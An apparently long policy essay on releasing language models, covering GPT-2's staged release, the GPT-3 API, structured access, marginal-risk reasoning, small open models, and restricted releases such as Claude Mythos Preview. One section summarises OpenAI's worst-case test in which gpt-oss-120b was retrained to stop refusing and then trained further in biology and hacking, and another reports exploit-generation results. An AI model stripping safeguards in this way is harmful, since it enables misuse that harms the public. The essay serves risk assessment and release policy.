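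Experiments and recorded cases both suggest that language models can write persuasive propaganda. In experiments, GPT-3's propaganda was nearly as persuasive as real propaganda, and when actual propagandists adopted a language model, their articles didn't become noticeably less persuasive. Both kinds of evidence also suggest that a small model can be enough. Single messages from Qwen1.5-7B were about as persuasive as those from the strongest models, and CopyCop seems to find an 8-billion-parameter model good enough.

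They don't agree, or at least don't meet, on the size of the harm. A campaign's effect on public opinion is roughly

number of readers × average change in each reader × share of the change that lasts

The experiments estimate the second and third terms, under favourable conditions. The records should supply the first, but they mostly contain counts of websites and articles. DC Weekly published about 650 articles a week, not far below the almost 1,000 items from the Internet Research Agency's 400 employees, but nobody has published how many people read them. A 19-point change in agreement would be alarming if it occurred among millions of readers, but trivial if there were only a few hundred.

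Neither the surveys nor the misuse records show what would have happened if GPT-2 or GPT-3 had been open from the start. Survey researchers choose who reads the text, so their results don't depend on who can get hold of the model. The records come from a time when OpenAI kept GPT-3 on its servers and few people could have run a model of that size at home anyway. OpenAI's 2022 account also doesn't cover what happened to the hundreds of people the company stopped, so it is unknown whether they gave up, went back to writing their own spam or would have downloaded the weights if they could.

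## Whether withholding achieved anything

Because models stronger than GPT-2 and GPT-3 are now free, it is tempting to conclude that OpenAI held its own models back for nothing. The argument runs like this:

- Anyone can now download a model stronger than GPT-2 or GPT-3.
- No disaster has followed.
- So OpenAI achieved nothing by holding those models back.

Stronger models are indeed free, but that shows only that the restraint ended, and it may still have done some good while it lasted. A delay can prevent harm in the meantime and give people a chance to prepare for what comes afterwards. It also makes everyone wait for the benefits:

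value of a delay = harm prevented meanwhile + later harm prevented by preparation − benefits lost by waiting

OpenAI achieved nothing only if both kinds of prevented harm were close to zero.

The claim that no disaster followed is probably true, because a disaster would be hard to miss. The records are much weaker evidence about smaller harms such as spam and fake reviews, since nobody logs what people do with an open model on their own computers.

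Clark (2024), in *Import AI 375*, looked back on the GPT-2 decision after five years. He had been OpenAI's policy director and later co-founded Anthropic, another AI company. He wrote that every misuse OpenAI had listed did happen, but mostly with much better models released far later, and that it did less damage than he and his colleagues expected. The most disruptive use, mass-producing low-grade text for money, wasn't on their list. OpenAI had imagined what an organisation as skilled as itself could do with GPT-2, and few such organisations exist. Misuse grew when simple interfaces such as ChatGPT appeared. If Clark is right, the main obstacle for most would-be abusers was that the models were hard to use, not that they lacked the weights, and OpenAI's own products did more to remove that obstacle than publishing the weights would have done.

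The lack of a disaster since 2023 is also weak evidence that none would have happened if OpenAI had published at once, because a model that did little harm in 2024 might have done more in 2020. In 2019, even readers who doubted GPT-2's news stories didn't suggest that a machine had written them. By 2024, a great many people had used ChatGPT, researchers had built detectors, and large developers routinely tested their models for dangerous behaviour before release.

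This objection is much stronger for GPT-3 than for GPT-2. OpenAI published the full GPT-2 in November 2019, when the public was hardly better prepared than in February, and no known disaster followed. GPT-3 had no comparable early release. The first open model to match it came out three months before ChatGPT, and few people had the hardware to run it.

### Was GPT-2 too easy to copy?

Critics said in 2019 that delaying GPT-2's full release was futile because other researchers would soon have an equivalent model. The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* quotes Chip Huyen, then an engineer at Nvidia, as saying that the staged release wasn't particularly useful because others could easily replicate the work, but that it might set a precedent. An assistant professor at New York University thought one person with enough computing power could replicate it in a month or two.

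In *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, a doctoral thesis based on 42 interviews with AI researchers, Shevlane calls the staged release a "partial success". He estimates that four to seven months passed before a malicious person could have downloaded a model like the full GPT-2. Hugging Face and the makers of Grover followed OpenAI's example and kept their larger models back, and a student in Munich who had planned to publish a replica changed his mind after talking to other researchers. But the two Brown University graduates published their replica, partly to show that it could be done, and a team in Google's cloud business was willing to give replicators free computing power.

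Shevlane argues that academic science is badly organised for this kind of cooperation. In 2020 one leading machine-learning conference accepted more than 1,000 papers from nearly 500 organisations. Universities have little power to stop researchers from publishing, and researchers' careers depend on it. A developer that wants to hold a model back must also show that it has an ability that is both dangerous and new, which is hard because progress usually comes in small steps. GPT-2 was only slightly better than earlier models on one standard test of predicting Wikipedia text, and a researcher joked about the idea that this made it dangerous. Others took OpenAI's warning as a bid for scientific credit.

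Clark's case against the decision rests partly on cost. He estimated that training GPT-2 cost $100,000 in 2019 and $500 in 2024, after doubling both rough estimates to be cautious, and concluded that nobody can control a technology that gets a hundred times cheaper in five years. Willison (2024), in *GPT-2 five years later*, put the cost of a GPT-2-class model at about $20. That figure is probably for the smallest version, because Karpathy still needed $73 to match the full model in 2026.

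Falling costs rule out permanent control, but they matter much less over nine months. A cost that falls 200-fold in five years at a steady rate falls by just over half in nine months. People copied GPT-2 quickly because it was cheap to begin with.

Clark also suspects that the delay backfired, and that fewer people would have built replicas if OpenAI had simply published GPT-2, because nobody would have wanted to prove OpenAI wrong. The Brown graduates' motives fit this. But similar models were coming anyway. About two weeks before OpenAI's announcement, Google researchers had suggested that their own new design could be used to generate long, realistic articles, and by August Nvidia had trained a GPT-2-style model more than five times as large. Even if Clark is right, the replicas couldn't have made GPT-2 available sooner than publishing it on the first day would have. The downside would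 have been that more groups learned to build such models.

OpenAI's defenders can reply that withholding GPT-2 was partly practice for later models. A senior member of OpenAI told Shevlane that the decision was also symbolic, and described the thinking behind it as "What if we take a stance and do something different to the default?" The same person expected the decision to look like a joke in 2019, but said that researchers had to start changing their habits then to be ready when it mattered, perhaps five years later. OpenAI gave a similar reason publicly in November 2019, when it completed the staged release as a test case even though larger models were already out.

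The staged release had mixed results as a rehearsal. The Decoder reports that releasing models in order of increasing size didn't catch on, and that developers instead tested models and added safeguards before releasing them. When Stability AI tried a staged release of its image generator Stable Diffusion in 2022, letting people use it online before publishing the weights, somebody leaked them after 12 days, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023). Huyen's guess about a precedent looks better since April 2026, when Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners, although that was seven years after GPT-2's staged release and the two cases differ a great deal.

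### What people did with the time

According to Stanford University's *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), OpenAI hoped that GPT-2's reduced release would allow time to test for bias, prepare for misuse and let society adapt.

OpenAI tested GPT-2 for bias and found, for example, that it associated the word "criminal" with men. The University of Oregon was developing further tests. OpenAI used its own results to write documentation warning users about the model's biases, which it could have done just as well after releasing the model.

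Researchers made more progress in preparing for misuse. In May 2019 OpenAI published samples of text from all four sizes of GPT-2, including the two it was still withholding. Its first simple detector was 74% accurate on the full model's text when each token was sampled from the whole vocabulary, and 93% when each was sampled from the 40 most probable tokens. Solaiman and colleagues found that a detector trained on a larger version's text also worked well on smaller versions, but one trained on a small version did badly on larger ones. Outside researchers therefore needed text from the withheld model, which OpenAI could supply without releasing the weights. Even the detector OpenAI released in November was too inaccurate to rely on by itself.

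Withholding models also hindered defenders. Grover's makers argued that developers should release large text generators because they help detect fake text. Their largest model recognised text from the Grover models with 92% accuracy. Solaiman and colleagues agreed that release had this benefit, but replied that it also enables misuse and that no detector is perfect.

It is much harder to tell whether society adapted. OpenAI testified in Congress in June 2019, talked to companies that disinformation campaigns might target, and drafted a legal agreement that other laboratories could use to share unreleased models. Solaiman and colleagues hoped the public would learn to be a little more skeptical of what they read, but nine months is very little time for that.

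OpenAI's four partner institutions could have done most of their research on a public model. Withholding the full GPT-2 gave them time to study it before abusers could get it, but OpenAI's monitoring found hardly anyone trying to misuse GPT-2. The delay therefore probably prevented little harm. It also did little to hold up useful work, since people were already using the smaller versions for grammar correction, computer code and creative writing.

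The delay was far longer for GPT-3. An open model took a little over two years to match it on MMLU, and a small one took about three. OpenAI used the time to learn how people abuse such a model, and found more spam and less disinformation than it had expected. Outsiders learned less. In 2020 OpenAI had tens of thousands of applicants for its academic access programme but was starting with "a very limited number" of researchers. Companies such as DeepMind also contributed to the delay by keeping their own stronger models private.

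Most of the preparation visible today came after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, when GPT-3's lead over open models was already ending. People rarely prepare for something they haven't seen, and ChatGPT showed the public what the technology could do while the weights stayed on OpenAI's servers. OpenAI had started the GPT-3 API as a private test, which gave it more control but alerted far fewer people.

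GPT-3.5 stayed ahead of small open models for about a year and a half. During that time Britain set up an AI Safety Institute to test leading models, a US executive order called for better screening of synthetic DNA purchases, and OpenAI published a framework for judging catastrophic risks. This was much more than anyone had done in the nine months when the full GPT-2 was withheld. But most of these measures concern more powerful future models, which might help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and do little about spam or fake news. They might also have come just as soon if GPT-3.5 had been open, since an open model could have worried governments more.

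### Abilities spread while the leaders move ahead

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain why withholding a model can work for a while but not for good. They start from a simple relation:

performance = f(money spent on training)

Chips get cheaper and developers find better training methods, so a given level of performance costs less each year and more developers can afford it. Pilz and colleagues call this the access effect. A given budget also buys better performance each year, which they call the performance effect. The developers with the largest budgets therefore tend to reach new abilities first, including dangerous ones, while their older abilities spread to others.

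The computing to train GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020. Two years later, the company Mosaic claimed it could match GPT-3 for a tenth of that, about $460,000. If the cost had kept falling at that rate, it would have been about $46,000 by 2024, which many university departments could afford. Phi-3-mini's main training run would cost an estimated $50,000 at 2026 prices, which suggests that this is the right order of magnitude.

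With the same tenfold improvement, a developer spending $4.6 million in 2022 could train a model that would have cost $46 million in 2020, assuming the savings apply equally to larger models. The leaders also spent more. GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million to train, about 22 times as much as GPT-3. So OpenAI could lose its lead at GPT-3's level and still be ahead overall.

Pilz and colleagues define the critical period as the time between the discovery of a dangerous ability and its spread to malicious people, when governments and developers can build defences. They warn that publishing an advanced model's weights ends this period immediately and irreversibly.

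Published weights matter more for GPT-3 than the falling cost of training, because few people with a laptop ever trained a model like it. They got one when Meta trained Llama 2 7B and released the weights. Pilz and colleagues assume in the basic version of their model that people can use only what they train themselves, but they also discuss published weights as a way around this. In practice, the critical period ends when any one of the developers able to build an equivalent model publishes the weights.

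The more developers there are, the sooner that is likely to happen. If n developers can build a model and each has the same independent chance p of publishing one in a given year, then

chance that nobody publishes that year = (1 − p)ⁿ

If each of three developers has a 10% chance of releasing its model, the chance that all three withhold is 73%. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that 29 organisations had trained models using more computing power than GPT-3 did by 2024. With 29 developers, the chance that all withhold falls to 5%. The 10% is invented, and real developers watch each other, so their decisions aren't independent. But the calculation shows why OpenAI's restraint could matter in 2020 and hardly at all four years later.

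Leading developers may be able to use their better models to defend people against older ones. The GPT-2 detectors are a small example, since training them on the largest version's text helped them catch text from the smaller versions. Pilz and colleagues add that this works badly where performance hits a ceiling, because further progress no longer helps the leader and others catch up. Short political messages seem to be such a case, since some small models already write them about as persuasively as the strongest ones. A company with a better model may therefore be unable to generate more persuasive propaganda to study, and perhaps has no better way to recognise propaganda.

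### OpenAI's reasons for the GPT-3 API

The case for keeping GPT-3 on OpenAI's servers depended on the three reasons that OpenAI gave in 2020, and they have aged differently.

One reason OpenAI withheld its models, to earn money for its research, had little to do with safety. Small open models didn't defeat this aim, since customers kept paying for GPT-3.5 after free models had matched it on many tests. The revenue was good for OpenAI, but whether it was good for the public depends on one's view of the research it funded, including the larger models that followed.

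GPT-3 was hard to run, and the API solved this for small businesses that could never have afforded the hardware. That justified offering an API but not withholding the weights, since people without the hardware would have lost nothing if OpenAI had also published them. Small models have since removed the difficulty, as a phone can now run one that beats GPT-3 on exams.

Of the three, only control over misuse justified withholding the weights on safety grounds. It worked to a degree while expelled customers had no comparable model to switch to. By early 2024, when OpenAI described cutting off state-backed hackers, the hackers could have replaced GPT-3.5 Turbo with Llama 2 70B, which scored about the same on Epoch AI's index. GPT-4 would have been much harder to replace.

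Withholding a model has some value even after substitutes exist. The hackers used OpenAI's service although open models were available, presumably because it was more convenient or better, and this let OpenAI watch them. Criminals and propagandists who switch to an open model have to set it up and may get worse results. These difficulties are a nuisance but don't prevent misuse, as CopyCop shows if Recorded Future is right that it now runs its own Llama models.

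The API also helped create the substitutes, because any customer could buy text like the textbooks generated by GPT-3.5 that Microsoft used to train its first Phi models. A provider can try to forbid customers from training rival models on its output, or limit how much each can request, but a low limit would also hinder ordinary customers who need a lot of text.

Whatever withholding the original GPT-3 achieved in 2020, none of the three reasons for it still applies. OpenAI no longer sells ordinary access to the model, and anyone who wants to misuse a model has better ones to choose from. OpenAI has still not published the weights, so researchers can't check the old scores or study how the model worked.

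### Structured access

OpenAI's API became the leading example in an argument about how developers should release AI. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) proposes that developers let people use a model without giving them what they would need to alter or copy it. It contrasts this with GPT-2's staged release, in which OpenAI chose only which files to publish and when. The smaller versions of GPT-2 were worse at writing fake news, but they were also worse at everything else, so limiting size was a very imprecise way to control use.

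Publishing only part of a system can also fail to separate good uses from bad ones. Microsoft released its chatbot DialoGPT without the last piece of code needed to produce text, because its replies were often offensive. Users could either do nothing with it or find replacement code online and use it however they liked. Shevlane argues that for technology of this kind, no amount of information enables only the good uses.

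A developer that keeps the model on its own servers can be more selective about how people use it. OpenAI treated some uses of GPT-3 as safe, such as extracting keywords from a passage, banned others, such as spam, and judged sensitive ones, such as writing social media posts, case by case. It encouraged narrow applications, such as one that puts a few sample questions and answers before each user's question to teach GPT-3 to answer only questions about mathematics. OpenAI could check that the application stayed narrow, change the rules later or withdraw an ability that turned out to be harmful. It can do none of this for a file on somebody else's computer. Shevlane calls control over local copies "an uphill struggle", though he describes some attempts, such as weights that stop working when someone alters them.

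The small models show a limit of structured access. Shevlane's safeguards against copying protect a particular model from its users, but they can't stop a competitor from training an equally good model from scratch and publishing it. Structured access therefore works only for abilities that few developers have, and only if all of those developers use it. Even then, they have to notice the abuse.

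Critics also object that structured access concentrates power in companies that profit from selling access. Shevlane replies that governments or independent bodies could set the rules. He adds that publishing a model lets each user use it freely but gives them no say over how others do, and that the already powerful may gain most, just as the police would still be the ones making arrests if everyone could buy handcuffs. This is convincing for surveillance software, which an employee can hardly turn on an employer, but less so for a general writing tool. A small company that runs Phi-3-mini doesn't depend on OpenAI's prices, rules or shutdown dates, while researchers who relied on GPT-3.5 lost it when OpenAI switched it off.

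OpenAI chose GPT-2's four partners itself. A staged release could be fairer if an outside body chose who gets early access. The Stanford report suggests a neutral board, so that testers needn't fear losing access if they publish embarrassing results.

### Preparing for abilities that will spread

If other developers will eventually publish an equivalent model, the people who might be harmed need protection that doesn't depend on keeping it secret. Bernardi and colleagues call this societal adaptation. They describe how an AI system leads to harm as a chain:

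development → spread → use → initial harm → wider impact

Withholding a model limits its spread. Adaptation deals with what happens afterwards, through measures that Bernardi and colleagues call avoidance, defence and remedy. Against a campaign of machine-written election lies, avoidance could mean making fake accounts harder to open or punishing people who interfere in elections. Defence could mean detection tools and warnings that help voters spot the lies. Remedy could mean a public investigation or, in extreme cases, rerunning the election. All of these measures apply whether the lies came from GPT-3 or from a small model on a laptop.

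The case for adaptation rests partly on the growing number of capable developers, which makes restriction harder every year, and partly on the side effects of restriction. A rule that stops a model from discussing viruses may hinder a terrorist, but it also hinders medical students. Better screening of DNA orders doesn't affect the students. Adaptation can be slow, though. Governments took decades to act against smoking after its dangers were widely understood.

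Bernardi and colleagues still recommend staged release for the most advanced systems, to give society more time to adapt. A delay is therefore worth most if someone uses it to build protection. OpenAI makes a similar point in its 2024 comment to the US government. It predicts that today's most advanced abilities will eventually spread widely, and compares a limited release to the way security researchers keep a software flaw secret until the maker has fixed it. But nobody had a comparable fix for the convincing fake text GPT-2 could produce, and OpenAI's detector was far from being one.

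By this standard, the work on GPT-2 was mostly defence, in the form of detectors and public education. Avoidance was largely up to social media companies and governments, which had other priorities and only nine months to act. But Solaiman and colleagues noted that the companies already relied on signals unrelated to the text itself, such as how fast an account writes, how many accounts share an internet address and who is connected to whom. Better language models don't make these signals useless. They can help a platform stop a network of fake accounts from spreading an article, but they can't stop CopyCop from publishing it on a website of its own.

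## Whether small models should face the test their predecessors faced

Microsoft, Meta and Google gave away models in 2024 that write better than the ones OpenAI had held back. The argument that this was inconsistent is short:

- OpenAI treated the writing ability of GPT-2 and GPT-3 as a reason for caution.
- Phi-3-mini, Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 write at least as well.
- The harm people can do with a model depends on its abilities. The number of parameters matters mainly because it limits who can run the model.
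- So the developers of the small models owed the public at least as much caution as OpenAI did.

Small size makes the argument stronger, because far more people can run Phi-3-mini than could ever have run GPT-3.

Before each stage of the GPT-2 release, OpenAI considered how convincing the model's text was, consulted partners and looked for misuse. A developer could take the same precautions with a later model and still publish it on the planned day, so applying this test doesn't commit anyone to withholding a model.

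Developers can answer the argument by saying that OpenAI's caution was a mistake, that the world has changed since, or that equally capable models were already available.

OpenAI found almost no misuse of GPT-2 in 2019, which partly supports the view that it was wrong to be cautious and that developers of equally capable models need not be. But a precaution can be reasonable while the danger is unknown and become unnecessary once somebody has checked. On that view, OpenAI was right to wait, and later developers could rely on what it learned. Those lessons apply much better to GPT-2 than to GPT-3.5, because OpenAI never published GPT-3.5's weights and so never saw what people would do with them.

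The claim that the world has changed is harder to check. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), at the Chinese AI safety organisation Concordia AI and the AI company Z.ai, set out a way to think about it in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*. They weigh society's exposure to harm (what a model enables, who might misuse it, and where people use it) against its capacity to absorb the harm. The same model can therefore be too dangerous in one year and acceptable in another. By 2024 the public was better prepared than in 2019, but running a model at home and finding a version without safeguards had also become much easier. A developer who relies on this defence needs evidence that the improvements outweighed the new dangers.

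If people could already download an equivalent model, publishing another might change very little. This argument can excuse a later developer without excusing the earlier one.

### How much a release adds

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, turned this idea into a method. They define marginal risk as the extent to which open models increase the risk of deliberate misuse beyond what closed models and older technologies already allow:

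marginal risk = risk with the release − risk without it

They propose six steps for estimating it:

- Identify the threat, including who would misuse the model, how, and with what resources.
- Work out how much of that harm happens already.
- Describe the existing defences.
- Look for evidence that open models add to the harm or get past those defences.
- Consider how easily defenders could respond to anything new.
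- State the assumptions and uncertainties.

Kapoor and colleagues checked seven published studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. The disinformation study showed that language models make text cheaper to produce, but not that propagandists needed more text. It also didn't compare the saving with the cost of running accounts and getting past moderators, which Kapoor and colleagues think is probably much larger.

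Several of the researchers worked for organisations that publish open models, including Meta, Hugging Face and EleutherAI, but their method doesn't always favour openness. They judged the marginal risk to be low for automated searches for software bugs. For fake sexual images of real people they judged it considerable, because open image models had made those much easier to produce and the harm was already well documented.

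They also warn that the method can't settle a release decision alone. It doesn't weigh risks against benefits, and it covers only dangers people have already thought of.

### Llama 3 8B in April 2024

A small group might use a language model to fill fake news sites with articles. DC Weekly had been doing this with an OpenAI model since September 2023, so the harm existed before Meta released Llama 3 8B. Social media companies were already looking for groups of linked accounts, whichever model wrote the text.

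Any estimate of what Llama 3 8B added depends on what it is compared with. The table uses MMLU scores, and each GPT score comes from a different set of tests.

| Compared with | How people could use it | Its MMLU score | Llama 3 8B's lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | download since November 2019 | 32.4 | 34.2 |
| GPT-3 | API since June 2020 | 43.9 | 22.7 |
| Mistral 7B | download since September 2023 | 64.2 | 2.4 |
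| GPT-3.5 Turbo (1106) | API since November 2023 | 71.4 | −4.9 |

Llama 3 8B was a large advance over GPT-2 and GPT-3, but a propagandist in April 2024 could already have downloaded Mistral 7B, which is about the same size and scored almost as well on MMLU. MMLU is a poor measure of a model's ability to write propaganda, and Llama 3 8B's lead over Mistral 7B was larger across Microsoft's twenty tests. The persuasion experiments are more relevant. In those, single messages from Qwen1.5-7B, which Alibaba had released in February 2024, were about as persuasive as those from the strongest models, which left little room for Llama 3 8B to do better.

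So Meta's release probably added little to the risk of propaganda. CopyCop apparently used Llama 3, but a model's misuse increases the total amount of propaganda only if the people misusing it would have produced less without it. CopyCop's operators could probably have altered Mistral 7B in the same way.

The estimate still rests on an assumption, since no experiment compared the two models at running a fake news site. A comparison with Llama 2 70B also has to account for hardware. That model scored about as well as Llama 3 8B on Epoch AI's index, but at 4 bits per parameter it takes up 35 gigabytes, compared with 4 for Llama 3 8B. It therefore can't replace the smaller model for someone with an ordinary laptop.

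### What Microsoft, Meta and Google wrote about risk

All three companies discussed safety when they released their small models, but none measured the risk against GPT-2 or GPT-3. Microsoft's Phi-3 report mentions GPT-2, but only to show how small leading models used to be. In the safety section, Microsoft describes training the model to behave safely, asking a separate team to provoke bad answers, and comparing the results with those of other small open models.

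Meta came closer to estimating marginal risk. Its model card for Llama 3 describes a test in which outside experts judged whether the model would help someone misuse chemical, biological or similar materials more than a web search would. Meta also compared how readily Llama 3 and models of similar programming ability would help with cyberattacks.

When Google released the first Gemma models in February 2024, it reasoned that they would hardly change the overall risk because larger open models already existed. It wrote in the Gemma 2 report that it had taken the same approach again, and it listed AI-generated disinformation among the dangers to weigh against the benefits of openness. It also tested how well the 27-billion-parameter version could persuade people, using its own closed Gemini models for comparison. This test is close to OpenAI's question about GPT-2, but Google ran it on the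 largest Gemma 2 model and not on the two small ones.

A year later, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI criticised the way developers had been assessing open models. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), they pointed out that the reports on the first Gemma models and on Llama 3 measured how often a model refused unsafe requests. Such a test covers only the released version, but a determined abuser can retrain the model until it stops refusing. Microsoft's comparison of Phi-3 with other small models has the same weakness.

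### Small steps that add up

If every developer compares its model only with the best one already available, each release can look harmless while the total risk keeps growing. Suppose a rule allows any release that raises the risk by no more than 5%. After 20 such releases, the risk is

1.05²⁰ ≈ 2.65 times what it was at the start

although no developer has broken the rule. *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an international scientific assessment, calls this a "boiling frog" scenario and recommends that companies or regulators first fix a level of risk they will tolerate. The next edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), repeats the warning.

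The small models of 2023 and 2024 show that a developer who can choose the comparison can make almost any release look small. In the Qwen team's tests, Llama 3 8B scored 2.4 MMLU points above Mistral 7B, and Qwen2.5 7B scored 7.6 points above Llama 3 8B. These steps are modest, but together they come to 10 points in a year. The step from Llama 2 7B to Mistral 7B was much larger, about 18 points in two months. Mistral could have compared its model with Llama 2 70B instead, which was already public and more capable, and the comparison would have shown no gain.

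Experts disagree about what a new model should be compared with. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends using marginal risk for dangers that AI makes worse but didn't create, such as cyberattacks, but notes that the baseline is often unclear. It could be a world with or without current AI, and it could include the company's own earlier models or only its competitors'. If companies also count models that they expect competitors to release, each may behave recklessly because it expects the others to.

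*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) rejects judging each open model only against the same company's previous open release, which it calls "a slippery slope". *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* reviews AI companies' safety policies, reports that the companies are inconsistent about which baseline they use, and suggests that they at least state which one they use.

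The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body set up by leading AI companies, says a fixed historical standard is consistent but could handicap a careful company if its rivals take less care. It says a marginal risk standard adapts to what rivals do but allows "risk creep". GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* adds that standards can collapse suddenly if one company's lapse leads many others to relax their safeguards at once.

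*marginal risk is bs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects to the concept of marginal risk and argues that its official use justifies unacceptable risks. An example shows why the objection has force. Suppose three developers each have an independent 80% chance of publishing an equally dangerous model. The chance that at least one publishes is 1 − 0.2³, or 99.2%. If one developer decides to hold back, the chance falls only to 96%, so each can truthfully say that its own release adds about 3 percentage points. But if all three held back, the chance would be zero. Even when marginal risk is a fair guide to what one company should do by itself, it can be a poor guide to what companies or governments should agree on together.

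It makes more sense to set a fixed standard by an amount of harm, such as how far a model helps an unskilled person do something seriously dangerous, than by GPT-2's level of ability. Nearly every open model since 2020 would fail a standard set at GPT-2's ability, including many that people use for ordinary work without harming anyone. On the published record, GPT-2 would easily pass a test based on harm, and small models from 2024 probably would too.

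Tse and colleagues instead base scrutiny on how a model compares with the best closed models. They recommend the most intensive checks for open models that exceed this frontier and only light ones, such as simplified evaluation, for those well below it. Under this rule, OpenAI was right to examine GPT-2 closely in 2019 because it was at the frontier. Microsoft owed Phi-3-mini much less scrutiny, although it writes better than GPT-2, because GPT-4 was far ahead of it. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* supports this difference by arguing that people understand the risks behind the frontier increasingly well, while a frontier model's dangers may be new.

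This explains the apparent inconsistency better than anything Microsoft wrote. But the rule has the same weakness as marginal risk, because the level that counts as "well below" rises as the frontier advances. Tse and colleagues accept that small increases can compound and want developers to review the cumulative trend periodically.

### OpenAI tests its own open models

Before releasing gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI had to decide for itself how much caution an open model needed. Its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes two questions the company investigated. The first, about absolute risk, was whether someone could retrain the larger model to reach the level OpenAI calls High in biology and chemistry or in hacking. A model at that level could significantly increase existing routes to severe harm. The second, about marginal risk, was whether the release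 would significantly advance what open models could do in biology.

Wallace and colleagues simulated an attacker who had strong engineers and several million dollars' worth of computing, but could not build a model like gpt-oss-120b from scratch. They first retrained gpt-oss-120b to stop refusing harmful requests. Its refusals fell to nearly zero, and its scores on general tests hardly changed. They then trained it further in each dangerous field.

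The retraining helped substantially in biology, partly because the model no longer refused, but it made little difference in hacking. The retrained model still scored below OpenAI's closed model o3 on all but one of the company's own biology tests, and led by one point on the other. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below High. In tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, the retrained model performed about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than the open model DeepSeek R1.

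OpenAI's safety advisers concluded that the retrained model did not reach High in either field. On most of the biology tests, another open model already matched or nearly matched gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add a small amount of biological risk. They probably overestimated how much gpt-oss added, because they had not retrained the rival open models in the same way.

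This was a much harder test than counting refusals, although OpenAI's partners had done something similar with GPT-2 in 2019. Wallace and colleagues retrained only the larger model, reasonably assuming that the smaller one, gpt-oss-20b, was less capable. But many more people can run gpt-oss-20b, so a complete test would have considered the number of likely users as well as maximum capability.

These worst-case tests also left out fake news, impersonation and spam, the dangers for which OpenAI had withheld GPT-2, because its framework for severe risks tracked biology and chemistry, hacking, and AI that improves itself. OpenAI seems to have decided that the earlier dangers no longer justify holding a model back, which is a defensible view given the evidence. Outsiders would have learned more if the company had compared gpt-oss with GPT-2 and explained what had changed.

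Wallace and colleagues wrote that developers should also consider absolute risk, because a series of open releases could reach dangerous levels "even without any clear step change improvements". They thought small open models could eventually reach High if abilities kept growing at a similar pace.

### Claude Mythos Preview and the bug that cheap models recognised

Anthropic's decision in April 2026 to limit access to Claude Mythos Preview resembled OpenAI's decision about GPT-2, but Anthropic had stronger evidence. It said the model had found thousands of serious security flaws, some decades old. It gave the model to eleven named partners, including Apple, Google and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software.

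Mythos Preview was also much better at using flaws. An exploit is a program that uses a bug to crash a computer or take control of it. The Decoder reports Anthropic's results from a test based on known flaws in the Firefox browser. Anthropic's previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, produced two working exploits in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181.

The security company AISLE soon questioned how special the model was. Fort, in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, reported giving eight cheaper models code containing one of the bugs Anthropic had showcased, a 17-year-old flaw in the FreeBSD operating system. All eight recognised it, including gpt-oss-20b, which uses only 3.6 billion parameters for each token. AISLE has an interest in this result because it builds its own bug-finding system and argues that such systems matter more than the model inside them.

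Gpt-oss-20b activates 3.6 billion parameters for each token, but it has about 20 billion in total. Different tokens activate different parameters, so the computer has to store all of them, and the model takes up more than five times as much memory as Phi-3-mini.

AISLE's test also covered only one part of finding and exploiting a security flaw. Someone working without help has to search perhaps hundreds of thousands of files for code worth examining, notice the flaw, tell it apart from many false alarms, and, to attack anything, build a working exploit. AISLE's researchers had already done the searching, so they gave each model the right piece of code, explained what it did, and asked for security flaws. This made the flaws much easier to find.

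Kapoor and colleagues had already shown in February 2024 that both ChatGPT and Llama 2 70B could spot a security flaw in a short piece of code. They judged the marginal risk of open models for finding bugs to be low, partly because defenders could use the same tools. But they assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools, and that better models would not greatly change the balance between attack and defence. Mythos Preview makes the second assumption much less plausible.

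False alarms are the main weakness in AISLE's result. After a critic raised the problem, AISLE gave six of the models the corrected version of the same code, three times each. Gpt-oss-120b recognised every time that the code was safe. The other five reported a flaw in at least one run, and gpt-oss-20b did so in all three. The models were wrong in 12 of 18 runs.

Suppose a program has 10,000 pieces of code, ten of which contain a serious bug, and a model flags all ten along with two-thirds of the rest. It would produce about 6,670 warnings, and only one in 667 would be real. The corrected code was a hard case because it looks almost the same as the faulty version, so the false-alarm rate on ordinary code is probably much lower. Even so, finding every known bug isn't enough if most of the warnings are false.

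Another bug that Anthropic showcased was subtler, and only gpt-oss-120b explained it fully. One of the other models labeled the code secure. Fort acknowledges that these experiments don't show that open models can find a flaw and exploit it without help. He argues that a company can still get good results by scanning everything with cheap models and building a system to filter out their mistakes. That may well be right for defenders, but it doesn't make the cheap models equal to Mythos Preview.

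AISLE's result therefore does little to undermine the case for Anthropic's restriction. Recognition was already widely available, so releasing Mythos Preview would have added little risk by spreading it. But the ability to build exploits was scarce, and a release could have added a lot of risk by making it more common.

### How far open models trail at hacking

A restriction like Anthropic's gives defenders time until an open model catches up. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimated on 16 October 2026 that open models trail closed ones by 6 to 7 months in cyber ability. The best open model was Z.ai's GLM-5.3. If the lag is counted from its August release, GLM-5.3 matched the best closed models of January or February, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

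Other groups have found similar lags. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured a lag of 4 to 7 months for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, down from 6 to 10 months for the open models it had tested in 2025 (*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*). CAISI (2026), the US government's centre for testing AI, judged GLM-5.2 similar in cyber ability to Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. AISI warned that its result doesn't predict how soon open models will repeat the recent jump made by Mythos Preview.

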